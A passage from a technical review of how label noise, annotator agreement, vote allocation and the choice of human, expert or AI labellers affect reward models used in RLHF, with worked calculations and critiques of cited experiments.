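Performance on ordinary chat and safety also held up better in Shen and colleagues' experiments, where neither changed much until 40% of the labels were flipped. Most of their models were too weak at reasoning and difficult chat to show a clear effect. The same problem affects RM-Bench. Even with clean labels, the Llama model was right on only 55.8% of mathematics pairs and 51.5% of coding pairs, which is so close to guessing that noise can't lower its accuracy much.

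The results for single categories are erratic, so the exact size of each drop is not very reliable. Reasoning accuracy fell to 61.9% with half the labels replaced, but was 72.4% with three-quarters replaced. In another test, moving every label up or down by one level raised reasoning accuracy to 88.1%, well above the clean result. Even the model trained entirely on arbitrary labels scored 66.8% on reasoning, but it scored 44.1% on difficult chat. It may have learned a superficial preference, like the one for length in Wu's experiment, that tends to favour the right answer in reasoning and the wrong answer in difficult chat.

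### Better labels or more labels

Developers with a fixed budget can buy more labels or more careful ones. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, varied both the number of labels and their quality. They note that picking the best response from a set requires ranking the responses correctly but doesn't require accurate scores. They call a reward model order-consistent if it ranks pairs in the same order as the true reward.

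Nobody can observe the true reward, so their theorem works through the annotators. It assumes that annotators choose the better response with a probability ξ that rises from 0.5 towards 1 as the true gap between the responses grows. The theorem has two conditions:

- The reward model disagrees with the annotators on at most a share δε of pairs, where δ is less than 1 and ε is less than 0.15.
- On all but a share κ of pairs, ξ is at least ε + √(1 − 3ε + ε²), which is 0.97 for ε = 0.05.

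The model then ranks at least this share of pairs correctly:

1 − 4ε − κ − δ

The idea behind the theorem is that a model that nearly always agrees with reliable annotators must be reliable too. But the theorem's guarantee is very weak for real data. Even a perfect reward model disagrees with the annotators whenever they make a mistake. If they are wrong on 5% of pairs, δε can't be smaller than 0.05, and the formula can then guarantee the right order for at most about 11% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. A simpler argument gives a better bound. The model can rank a pair wrongly only if the annotator was wrong or the model disagreed with the annotator, so its error rate can't exceed the sum of those two rates. If each is 5%, the model ranks at least 90% of pairs correctly.

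Sun and colleagues used a gold reward model to label pairs of responses to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They set the probability of a correct label to σ(β × gap), where the gap is the difference between the two responses' gold scores, so mistakes were most common on close pairs. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 lowered the overall error rate from 38% to 5%, with 40,000 labels in each run. In another set of runs, they kept β at 1 and varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000. The reward models they trained were small networks or decision trees that took a fixed numerical summary of each response as input. For every test prompt, each reward model selected the response it scored highest out of 500, and the gold model scored that response.

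The standard Bradley–Terry model did best when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. At higher error rates, performance declined less with an ordinary classifier, which predicts whether a response won its comparison from that response alone. The classifiers also improved more consistently as the number of labels grew. The effect of label noise therefore depends partly on the training method, and a developer who can't afford cleaner labels may get some of the same benefit by changing the loss.

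Sun and colleagues don't calculate how many extra labels a given improvement in quality is worth, but their noise formula allows a rough estimate. If rewards follow a bell curve, β = 1 corresponds to an error rate of about a third. With uniform flips, cutting the error rate from a third to 5% would help about as much as collecting seven times as many labels. When annotators make most of their mistakes on close pairs, the benefit depends on the true reward gap between the two responses. At a gap of 0.3, a label at β = 1 is right 57% of the time, the majority of nine such labels is right 68% of the time, and a single label at β = 10 is right 95% of the time. At a gap of 3, a label at β = 1 is already right 95% of the time, so a better annotator would help little.

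Good labels on close pairs should matter most when the reward model is used to choose among many strong candidates, as it was here with 500 responses. But a reward model also learns about a close pair from similar pairs, so the advantage is probably smaller in practice than in this example.

Adding more labels eventually improves the policy very little. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. As long as the policy could move far enough from its starting point, the improvement in gold reward grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Taken at face value, this means that increasing the labels from 5,000 to 40,000 raises the improvement by only 12%, and increasing them from 40,000 to 300,000 raises it by another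 9%.

The same curve implies that random noise reduces the improvement only modestly when labels are plentiful. If errors made 300,000 labels only as useful as a seventh of that number, the improvement would fall by about 8%. These percentages are rough because they leave out the formula's constants, which depend on how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. They also apply only to errors that average out.

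The topic of the labels can matter more than their number. Shen and colleagues found that 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF produced a better reward model for safety questions than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Doubling the size of SafeRLHF raised accuracy on its own held-out pairs by an average of 2.4–4.7%, depending on the model, and larger models gained less from extra data. On RewardBench, extra data often didn't improve results and sometimes worsened them.

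### Real mistakes are not spread evenly

Uniform flips are convenient because the experimenter knows exactly how much noise there is. Researchers also use them to test training methods designed for noisy labels. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), for instance, flips 10% to 40% of the labels in a toy dataset that compares images of handwritten digits, with the digit as the reward. Unlike uniform flips, real annotators' mistakes are more common on some kinds of pairs than on others.

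Wu reversed 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the smallest gaps between scores or those with the largest. Reversing the smallest-gap pairs erased nearly everything both reward models had learned, while reversing the largest-gap pairs left most of it intact. For DeBERTa, reversing the smallest-gap pairs changed 40% of preferences and reversing the largest-gap pairs changed 23%, compared with 44% when half of all labels were flipped at random.

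This result is surprising because a reversed label on an obvious pair conflicts with more of the other labels, so it should do more harm. Wu argues that a reward model learns disproportionately from close calls. That can't be the whole explanation, because under the Bradley–Terry loss an obvious pair with the wrong label produces a larger gradient on the scores than any other pair. The test was also harsher than ordinary uncertainty, because Wu reversed every label in the group, and an annotator who can't tell two responses apart still picks the better one about half the time. The experiment is closer to annotators consistently misunderstanding difficult questions, as those without the relevant expertise might.

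Another problem is that the "clean" datasets in these experiments already contain mistakes. According to Wu, researchers agreed with the HH-RLHF annotators on only 63% of pairs. If both groups made independent mistakes at the same rate, each was wrong on about 25% of pairs. Flipping 30% of the labels at random would then raise the total error rate to about 40%. In one of Wu's own experiments, the 50 participants agreed with the HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of pairs. Differences in taste could explain part of the disagreement in both cases.

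The experiments therefore measure the effect of adding random errors to a dataset, which may be quite different from the benefit of removing existing ones. UltraFeedback was among the most robust datasets in Shen and colleagues' tests, with every model keeping at least 93% of its peak accuracy. Yet Wu recounts that a bug had corrupted some of its ratings, and that correcting them changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug by reading the data, months after the dataset's release. A reward model trained on the faulty ratings could have scored well on held-out pairs, because the bug would have affected the labels on those pairs too.

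## Annotator agreement and the choice of pairs

Developers can't see which labels in a real dataset are wrong, so many of them rely on agreement between annotators, and some train only on pairs where everyone gave the same label. This favours careful annotators, but it also favours easy pairs. If careful judges would choose response A with probability p and a fraction ε of votes then flips, two annotators give the same label with probability

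agreement = ½ + 2(1 − 2ε)²(p − ½)²

The factor (1 − 2ε)² depends on the annotators and (p − ½)² depends on the pair, but agreement measures only their product. Annotators who make no errors agree 58% of the time on a pair with p = 0.7, while annotators who flip a fifth of their votes agree 65% of the time on a pair with p = 0.95. A developer who ranked pairs by agreement would therefore rank the second pair higher, even though its annotators made more errors.

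The same people can agree more often on some kinds of pairs than on others. Gooding and Mansoor note that the researchers on Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy, but about 80% of the time when one was a human-written reference and the other came from a weaker model.

People also agree with themselves less often on close pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of preferences about how language models use memory, annotators judged 75 comparisons a second time and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had first called one response much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, chance could explain the difference. The researchers then tested their models only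 on the "much better" pairs, which made the labels cleaner but the test easier.

### Four training sets sorted by agreement

Gooding and Mansoor tested whether high-agreement pairs make better training data. They built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from the Reddit summarisation data, using only pairs that more than one annotator had judged. MAX contained the pairs with the highest agreement and MIN those with the lowest, and in both they favoured pairs with many votes. DIST covered the range of agreement in the original data, and RAND was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other randomly chosen pairs. The DIST model improved fastest and reached the highest accuracy, while the MIN model was clearly worse than the other three.

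They also compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings from SummEval, a dataset of machine-written summaries of news articles. The table gives the Kendall rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The table uses the most accurate version of each reward model. The averages are simple means of the four columns. ROUGE-1, included for comparison, measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

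| Scored by | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIN | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| MAX | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| DIST | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| RAND | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

DIST did best on coherence and relevance, which non-experts find difficult to judge, but it was far behind MAX and RAND on factual consistency. Gooding and Mansoor worry that high-agreement pairs teach superficial features of good summaries. The MAX model's score of 0.75 for factual consistency doesn't fit that explanation well, since checking a summary against its source isn't a superficial test. Perhaps annotators agree most readily when one summary contains an obvious mistake.

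Finally, they used each reward model to train a policy based on T5-small (about 60 million parameters) and graded the policies with three versions of ROUGE. The DIST reward model led to the highest scores before overfitting began, and MIN led to the lowest. Training with the MAX reward model did not improve scores on ROUGE-2 or ROUGE-L, which measure shared word pairs and shared word sequences, even though that reward model had done well on the held-out pairs.

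The policy results are the weakest part of the experiment. The MAX and RAND reward models correlated better with the experts' ratings than ROUGE-1 did on all four qualities, and DIST did so on three. ROUGE-L correlated even less than ROUGE-1, at 0.07 to 0.29. The policies' final scores therefore came from a less reliable measure than most of the reward models being tested. A policy that learned to write better summaries than the Reddit references could even score lower for it. T5-small may also be too weak to benefit from the finer distinctions that a 13-billion-parameter reward model can make.

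The training sets were small, and Gooding and Mansoor note that RAND ended up with a mix of agreement levels close to that of DIST. The results are therefore better evidence against keeping only the easiest or hardest pairs than for deliberately mixing them. The experiment also doesn't show why MIN did so badly. Its pairs may have been too close for a model to learn much from them, or the labels may have been too noisy, since labels on evenly split pairs are little better than random.

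In a more recent experiment, selecting pairs for agreement had almost no effect, and neither did using three votes per pair instead of one. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes the development of chatbots that play characters in a social app. The team collected three votes on each pair and trained reward models on the unanimous pairs alone, on all the votes, or on one randomly chosen vote per pair. On test pairs with unanimous labels, the models that score one response at a time were right 70.9%, 70.6% and 71.0% of the time, respectively, compared with 66.8% before this training.

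On test pairs labelled by one random vote, the same models scored between 58.9% and 60.2%, compared with 59.0% before training, so the improvement almost disappeared. Much of this is because noisy test labels shrink measured gains. The untrained model's advantage over guessing was 16.8 points on the unanimous pairs and 9.0 on the randomly labelled ones, so a four-point gain should shrink to about two, which is easy to miss. The team recommends unanimous labels for testing and accepts single votes for training. However, its annotators judged how engaging a reply was, which is largely a matter of taste, and the team warns that tasks demanding factual precision may need stricter standards.

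Choosing clear pairs can still help when the labeller is weak. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a language model with 125 million parameters labelled pairs for a model ten times its size. Training on the 30% of pairs it was most confident about gave an average accuracy of 70.0% according to a gold reward model, compared with 66.7% for training on all pairs. The labeller probably mislabels many of the pairs it is unsure of, so dropping those pairs removes many errors.

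### Ambiguous labels and close pairs

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, tested the effect of ambiguous pairs in a simulation with two possible responses to each prompt, a known reward function and 16,384 training pairs. To make between 10% and 80% of the pairs ambiguous, they replaced the true probability that one response beats the other with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6. They then trained a small neural network and measured its regret, meaning the true reward lost by picking the response with the higher predicted score instead of the better one. As the share of ambiguous pairs grew, regret rose and became more variable. Luo and colleagues take this as support for careful curation and possibly for removing ambiguous pairs.

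But the simulation made only the labels ambiguous and left the true rewards as far apart as before, as if the annotators had stopped noticing real differences. On average, half of these ambiguous labels are wrong, so making 80% of pairs ambiguous is roughly the same as flipping 40% of the labels. By the earlier formula, that multiplies the number of labels needed by 25.

Annotators can also disagree about a pair because the two responses are almost equally good. Choosing the worse one then does very little harm, and training on the split votes correctly leads the reward model to give the two responses similar scores. A filter that discards every pair with a split vote removes these pairs along with the mislabelled ones.

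Luo and colleagues also prove that clear preferences make errors in the reward model less costly. If the squared error of the learned reward is E, their upper limit on regret is proportional to

E^(1 / (3 − 2α))

Here α measures how rarely the best response is only narrowly ahead. It is 0 when nothing is assumed about the gaps and nearly 1 when the best response almost always wins clearly. Reducing E to an eighth of its value halves the limit when α is 0 and divides it by almost eight when α is close to 1. However, α describes the prompts the policy will have to answer, so deleting close pairs from the training data doesn't raise it.

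### How reward models score disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues count a pair as disputed if the annotators chose different winners and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 are disputed. Besides length and ambiguous prompts, formatting and aesthetic taste were frequent causes. Among the disputed pairs they sorted, formatting played a part in 20% of those from MultiPref and 32% of those from HelpSteer2, and taste in 14% and 22%. Another 20% of the sorted MultiPref pairs involved two refusals that differed in how they turned the user down.

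The reward models Zhang and colleagues tested often scored one response clearly above the other even when annotators disagreed about which was better. Ideally, the two scores would be similar. The models were based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and one was trained to predict HelpSteer2's numerical ratings after the annotators' scores were combined. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most called a tie. The average gap was 1.22 on disputed pairs, rising to 1.34 where annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions. The paper describes the scores on disputed pairs as similar to those on agreed ones, but for this model the average gap on disputed pairs was about halfway between the gaps for agreed winners and ties. The gap on strongly disputed pairs was closer to the one for agreed winners.

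Training on every vote instead of the majority label made little difference to accuracy. Measured against all the annotators' labels, accuracy fell from 66.3% to 64.8% on MultiPref and from 68.3% to 67.8% on HelpSteer2, small changes for tests of 500 pairs each. But the model became less confident. On MultiPref pairs with an agreed winner, the average probability it gave to its preferred response fell from 0.79 to 0.67, and on agreed ties it fell from 0.66 to 0.58.

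Zhang and colleagues found that low model confidence, measured as a small gap between the two responses' scores, did not help identify pairs that annotators strongly disputed. They tested this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen disputed pair has a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Standard Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, whether they were trained on majority labels or on every vote.

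A single score can't show both how good a response is on average and how much people disagree about it. Two bland answers may get equal scores because annotators have no strong preference, but so may two answers that each please half the annotators and annoy the rest. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict a mean and a variance for each response. It was as accurate as the best standard models, at 66.4% on MultiPref and 68.4% on HelpSteer2. It was also better at detecting disputes, with AUROC rising to 0.615 and 0.582, though it still misses many of them.

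A policy trained on the usual scores will tend to adopt one side's taste, and the same bias can affect its evaluation. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts in the benchmark WildBench that their model rated most divisive. In 21 of them, some responses complied with the request and others refused, and the AI judge always preferred those that complied. A policy deliberately trained to refuse such requests would therefore score lower.

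### Annotators who disagree with themselves

If annotators contradict their own earlier answers, their disagreements with each other can't all come from stable differences in taste. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) looks for such contradictions in two datasets that use 100-point scales: PRISM, where people rate chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, where they rate how harmful a prompt is. It compares the scores the same person gave to very similar items and counts a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent.

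In PRISM, 136 of 683 comparisons (19.9%) were inconsistent. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The figure for PluriHarms was 35.7%, but more than half of those comparisons involved prompts that the team considered different in harmfulness, so some of the differences in score were justified. Of the 281 comparisons between equivalent prompts, 29% had scores that differed by more than 15 points. One person scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and 0.

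Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted 44 inconsistencies in PRISM, all with identical prompts, responses and models, by likely cause. They attributed 57% to people having no real opinion about the content, as with the greeting. Another 32% seemed to come from people forming an opinion on the spot. For example, one annotator scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. These categories are the researchers' interpretations, since nobody asked the annotators what they had been thinking.

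Such errors don't seem to average out. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Part of this difference may be an artefact of the scale, because strict annotators who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to differ from themselves by 15 points and so will look consistent. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, though the new verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate. Filtering by consistency can therefore change whose standards the reward model learns. The annotators' demographic and psychological traits did little to predict who would be inconsistent.

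Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. Their data are also scores for single items, and comparisons between items may be more stable. An annotator who is 20 points harsher one day than the next gives inconsistent scores but could still rank two responses in the same order.

### Repeat votes or new pairs

Suppose annotators are right 75% of the time and err independently. The majority vote of three annotators is then right with probability 0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, or 84.4%. Collecting three votes on one pair therefore makes its label more accurate, but the same money could pay for one vote on each of three pairs.

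By the factor used earlier, a label with flip rate ε is worth about (1 − 2ε)² of a clean label on a close pair. At ε = 0.25, a single vote is worth 0.25 of a clean label, so votes on three new pairs are worth 0.75. The majority label from three votes on one pair has a flip rate of 15.6% and is worth only 0.47. Training on the distinction between 3–0 and 2–1 votes raises this to 0.52. Keeping only unanimous pairs yields an average of just 0.38 per three votes, because although 96% of their labels are right, more than half of all pairs are discarded.

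Repeated votes on the same pair become more competitive when annotators are less reliable, but lower reliability alone does not reverse the result. A high enough cost of obtaining a new prompt and two responses can reverse it. The last column of the table shows the cost, measured in votes, at which three votes per pair match one.

| Each annotator is right | Majority of three is right | Value of three new pairs | Value of one majority label | Break-even cost of a new pair |
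|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 1.92 | 0.89 | 4.1 votes |
| 75% | 84.4% | 0.75 | 0.47 | 1.2 votes |
| 60% | 64.8% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.7 votes |

Generating two more responses usually costs much less than an annotator's time, so for ordinary chat, labelling new pairs should be a better use of the budget than relabelling old ones. Relabelling makes more sense when a specialist has to write each prompt, or when a developer has only a few thousand real questions from the intended users and has already labelled them all. It can also help a large reward model that would otherwise memorise single wrong labels.

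Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) reached a similar conclusion for image classification in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*. They found that when unlabelled examples cost almost nothing and annotators are good enough, it is best to label as many examples as possible once each. Anthropic took a similar approach with its helpfulness and harmlessness data. Its researchers hoped that diverse data would give about as good a return on investment as a smaller dataset with more checking, according to a passage quoted in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025).

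If anything, the calculation overstates the benefit of repeated labels, because it assumes that every pair is equally difficult. Suppose annotators are right 95% of the time on half the pairs and 55% on the other half. They are still right 75% of the time on average, but a majority of three is right only 78.4% of the time. Most of the extra votes on the easy pairs confirm a correct label, and those on the hard pairs barely help.

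Collecting repeat votes only where early votes conflict avoids some of this waste. *Minority Reports* (2025) reports that deciding for each image when to stop collecting votes cut annotation costs by 35% while preserving more than 99.9% of the majority labels. That saving is relative to collecting a full set of votes on every image, which may be a poor use of the budget to begin with. *ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) estimates at each step whether another vote on an old example or a first vote on a new one would be more informative. On image and tabular data, this method trained more accurate classifiers with far fewer annotations than many common alternatives.

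A developer still needs repeat labels on some pairs to learn how often annotators disagree, and cannot estimate a reward model's true accuracy from noisy test labels without that figure. Repeat labels can also show which annotators are unreliable. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) alternates between estimating the right label for each pair and estimating how often each annotator departs from it. Khetan and colleagues can do something similar with one label per example by comparing each annotator's labels with the trained model's predictions, provided each annotator labels enough examples. Both methods assume that every example has one right answer, so an annotator with unusual but consistent taste in length or formatting would look the same as a careless one.

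## Labels from crowd workers, experts and AI systems

Collecting more votes, or spreading them over more pairs, does not change each annotator's error rate. Developers can instead change who does the labelling. Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, gets its labels from users who vote on answers to their own questions. Other developers pay annotators, recruit people with relevant degrees, or use a language model to choose the preferred answer.

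Researchers compare labels from crowd workers, experts and AI systems in two ways. Some have a second judge relabel the same pairs, so that only the labels change. Others train reward models on whole datasets from different sources. These datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and size, so one reward model may beat another for reasons other than better labels.

### An AI judge relabels 155,000 Arena votes

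Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to relabel 155,577 pairs of responses on which Arena users had voted, excluding ties and multi-turn conversations. The model read each prompt with both responses and chose a winner, which matched the user's choice on 68.12% of pairs.

That figure doesn't show whose labels are better. If users and Gemini make independent mistakes at rates ε₁ and ε₂, they agree on this share of pairs:

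agreement = ½ + ½(1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂)

A 68.12% agreement rate between users and a judge is equally consistent with the users being wrong on 25% of pairs and the judge on 14%, or the users on 15% and the judge on 24%.

Driss and colleagues then trained reward models with half a billion parameters on 45,000 pairs labelled by the users, on 110,000 other pairs labelled by Gemini, and on both sets together. They drew the two sets at random from the same pool, so the prompts and responses are of the same kind. Models trained on the users' labels had the lowest loss on held-out pairs, those trained on Gemini's labels had a much higher loss, and those trained on both were in between.

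The order changed when the team gave some pairs more weight than others. Their method trains the reward model for a while, calculates how a slightly higher weight on each pair would have changed the loss on a small trusted dataset, and raises the weights of the pairs that would have lowered it. With these weights, Gemini's labels performed much closer to the users' labels, and the mixture did better than either alone. However, the trusted dataset contained 3,000 pairs with human votes, so even the "Gemini only" model had some human guidance.

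The test also favours the users' labels because its 547 pairs come from Arena too. They belong to a subset called Expert, a name that describes the prompts, not the voters. A reward model trained on Arena votes learns the voters' tastes as well as their judgement, and both raise its score when it is tested on more Arena votes.

Loss also penalizes a confident model more heavily than accuracy does. Suppose a quarter of the test votes are random errors. A reward model that always gives the better response a 95% chance of winning ranks every pair correctly, but its loss is 0.79, worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each response a 50% chance. A model that gives the better response a 75% chance has a loss of 0.56. One AI judge probably contradicts itself less often than thousands of users contradict each other, so a reward model trained on its labels may become more confident than the test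 votes justify. The experiment therefore shows that Gemini's labels predict Arena votes less well than other Arena votes do, but Gemini's judgements could still be as good as the users' or better.

Driss and colleagues had a second test set that could have helped settle this. It covers science, mathematics and coding, and its labels come from annotators with relevant qualifications or from checks of mathematical correctness. But they report results on it only for reward models trained on users' votes.

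### Careless users

Users know what they wanted from their own prompts, while an outside annotator has to guess, but users don't have to read both answers. Driss and colleagues also obtained 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as the work of bots or adversarial users. Adding these to the training data raised the loss, especially when there were few genuine votes. Learned weights reversed the increase in almost all cases.

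Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find careless users without checking any individual label. They give each user an attentiveness η between 0 and 1. If a share p of people would prefer response A, the user picks it with probability

½ + η(p − ½)

This is the flip formula with η = 1 − 2ε, so a user who clicks at random has η = 0. To estimate η, the developer pairs responses from a stronger and a weaker model and counts how often each user picks the stronger model's response. Suppose a fully attentive user would pick it 70% of the time, while a random clicker would pick it 50% of the time. After 25 votes, the standard error is about 10 points, so the 20-point gap between the two users is only two standard errors. After 100 votes, the gap is four standard errors.

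As with flip rates, the votes alone don't show whether a user is careless or the models are close in quality. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time may be fully attentive, or η may be 0.2 and the stronger model's true win rate may be 100%. Cai and Li therefore suggest estimating the true win rate from a few tens of prompts labelled by engineers or language experts.

The main analysis also assumes that the rate is the same for every user. Under that assumption, someone who asks only easy questions, which both models answer well, would look careless, and so would someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style.

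### Comparing whole datasets

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets, using the same recipe, and tested each model on seven benchmarks. The table shows results for five of the datasets, with a separate column for the benchmark that consists of votes from Chatbot Arena.

| Training data | Who labelled it | Accuracy on Arena votes | Average of seven benchmarks |
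|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | An AI system | 64.4% | 68.8% |
| HelpSteer3 | Paid annotators, with relevant qualifications for science and code | 65.5% | 68.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | Paid annotators | 61.5% | 63.6% |
| Arena, 55,000 votes | Users | 67.1% | 62.5% |
| Arena, 100,000 votes | Users | 69.4% | 61.7% |

Of the 39 datasets, the two from Arena gave the best results on Arena votes, but their averages were among the lower ones. Driss and colleagues took part of their training data from the larger Arena dataset, which is another reason to doubt that a test on Arena votes is neutral between users' labels and Gemini's.

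The table can't show how much the annotators' expertise matters. HelpSteer3, from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), scores 4.6 points higher than HelpSteer2, but the two datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as their labels. The training recipe matters too. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) had three to five annotators compare each pair of responses and dropped pairs without a clear preference. It reports a reward model that scored 94.1% on RewardBench, while Liu and colleagues' recipe reached 83.7% with the earlier HelpSteer2 data.

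For the Chinese dataset in *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) collected 37,618 comparisons from human annotators and 332,370 from GPT-4o, and trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on each part. The model trained on human labels had about a ninth as many comparisons, but on their own human-labelled benchmark it was more accurate than the model trained on GPT-4o labels, by 7.4 points on prompts from public datasets and 8.0 points on instructions written by real users.

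The benchmark uses the same labelling procedure as the human part of the training data, so it favours that part. But the reward model trained on the human labels also did better on RewardBench, an English benchmark that other researchers built, scoring 89.7% against 82.2% for the one trained on the GPT-4o labels. Wen and colleagues say the human part performed poorly there, and it did score below a filtered version of the GPT-4o labels (90.9%), their combined dataset (91.9%) and the best public reward models (94.3%).

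Some of the human labels' advantage over GPT-4o may come from the unusual procedure used to produce them, and not from the use of human annotators. Each prompt had about five responses, which annotators compared three at a time in five overlapping groups. An algorithm then looked for contradictions, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and treated the responses in each such loop as tied.

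### Giving annotators search engines and AI tools

Liu and colleagues went on to build a much larger dataset, in which people and language models share the work. They gathered 40 million pairs from public sources and split the curation into two stages. The first ran for eight rounds, each with these steps:

1. Language models write notes on each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a good answer needs, and a guideline for judging this particular pair.
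2. Annotators check some of the pairs with the help of these notes. They may consult search engines and language models, and they have to use a search engine for factual claims and have a model run any code. The final decision must be their own. The results are the gold labels.
3. The team trains a reward model on pairs that language models have labelled and tests it on the gold pairs. For every gold pair it gets wrong, they fetch eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For those it gets right, they fetch fewer as its confidence rises, down to one at 90%.
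4. Several language models label the new pairs by majority vote, after seeing the most similar gold pairs as examples.

The second stage automatically applied the resulting reward models to the remaining pairs, leaving 26 million pairs. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per label.

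To compare methods, the team relabelled the gold pairs in four ways and counted how often each method reproduced the gold label:

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models guided by human labels | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

These figures measure agreement with the gold labels, which is not the same as accuracy. The gold labels came from annotators who had AI notes and tools, so a method that uses the same aids has an advantage over people who work without them. In the last row, the language models had also seen gold labels for similar pairs, so some of the rise from 76% to 84% may reflect closer imitation of this team's annotators, especially on subjective pairs. The division into columns is also approximate, because language models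 sorted the pairs, and human checkers agreed with their objectivity classifications 87.4% of the time.

A separate experiment tested whether assistance leads to better reward models. The same annotators labelled three sets of pairs with a similar mix of tasks, and the team used each set to improve a reward model that averaged 71.0% on the benchmarks.

| What the annotators had | Reward model's average | Gain |
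|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4% | 0.4 |
| AI-written notes as well | 72.1% | 1.1 |
| Notes, search engines and language models | 74.2% | 3.2 |

Reward models trained on the three sets before the experiment had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided labels may not be real. The 3.2-point gain from aided labels is too large to explain this way, but we can't tell how much of it came from looking up facts and how much from asking a stronger model. The annotators could use most of the leading models of the time, so the reward model may have partly learned those models' judgments.

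The language models filtered the data much less effectively without human labels. In the first round, the reward model improved by 0.1 points when the language models filtered the data on their own, compared with 2.3 points when people did the filtering. Over all eight rounds, a pipeline without human guidance raised the average from 71.0% to 74.2%, while one with human guidance raised it to 79.0%. With the original labels and no filtering, the average rose only from 70.0% to 72.2%.

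In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not raise the reward model's score above its starting value. If the labelling errors were independent random flips, that many pairs should have helped even at a high flip rate, unless they contained little new information. A lack of new information can't fully explain the result, because pairs from the same sources did improve the model after curation. Errors that repeat across many pairs are a better explanation, and a plausible one here, because language models labelled much of the public data. However, curation also removes pairs that are off-topic or too close to call, so some of the benefit may be unrelated to wrong labels.

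The improvement carried over to policies. Reinforcement learning with an older Skywork reward model of the same size lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy's average on four chat benchmarks from 33.2 to 31.6, while the new reward model raised it to 40.9. The two reward models differ in both the amount and the quality of their training data, so the gap can't be attributed to labels alone.

### Which judge for which pairs

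In the table of agreement with gold labels, AI judges seem to do best where an answer can be checked. Language models alone scored 6 points below unaided people on objective pairs and 13 points below them on subjective ones. Liu and colleagues consider tool-using language models more reliable than ordinary annotators on mathematics and code, because few annotators are experts in every such problem.

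This is a recent development. *HRLAIF* (2024), which used GPT-3.5 as a judge, found the opposite. GPT-3.5's labels were much less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions, and the researchers had to split the labelling of mathematics and multiple-choice questions into several stages to make it more accurate. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs with one objectively correct answer, Liu and colleagues list GPT-4o's accuracy as 59.8%, not far above guessing, and that of the reasoning model o3-mini as 86.2% in its strongest setting. GPT-4o also supplied the AI labels in *CHEEMS*, so a newer judge might narrow the gap that Wen and colleagues found, at least on questions with a right answer.

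Human labels still seem to have an advantage over AI labels on matters of preference. Wen and colleagues relabelled their own benchmark with GPT-4o and used both versions to grade 26 reward models. They then had each reward model choose the best of 32 responses and measured the quality of its choices. The human-labelled version predicted these results better, even on two tests where GPT-4o was the grader.

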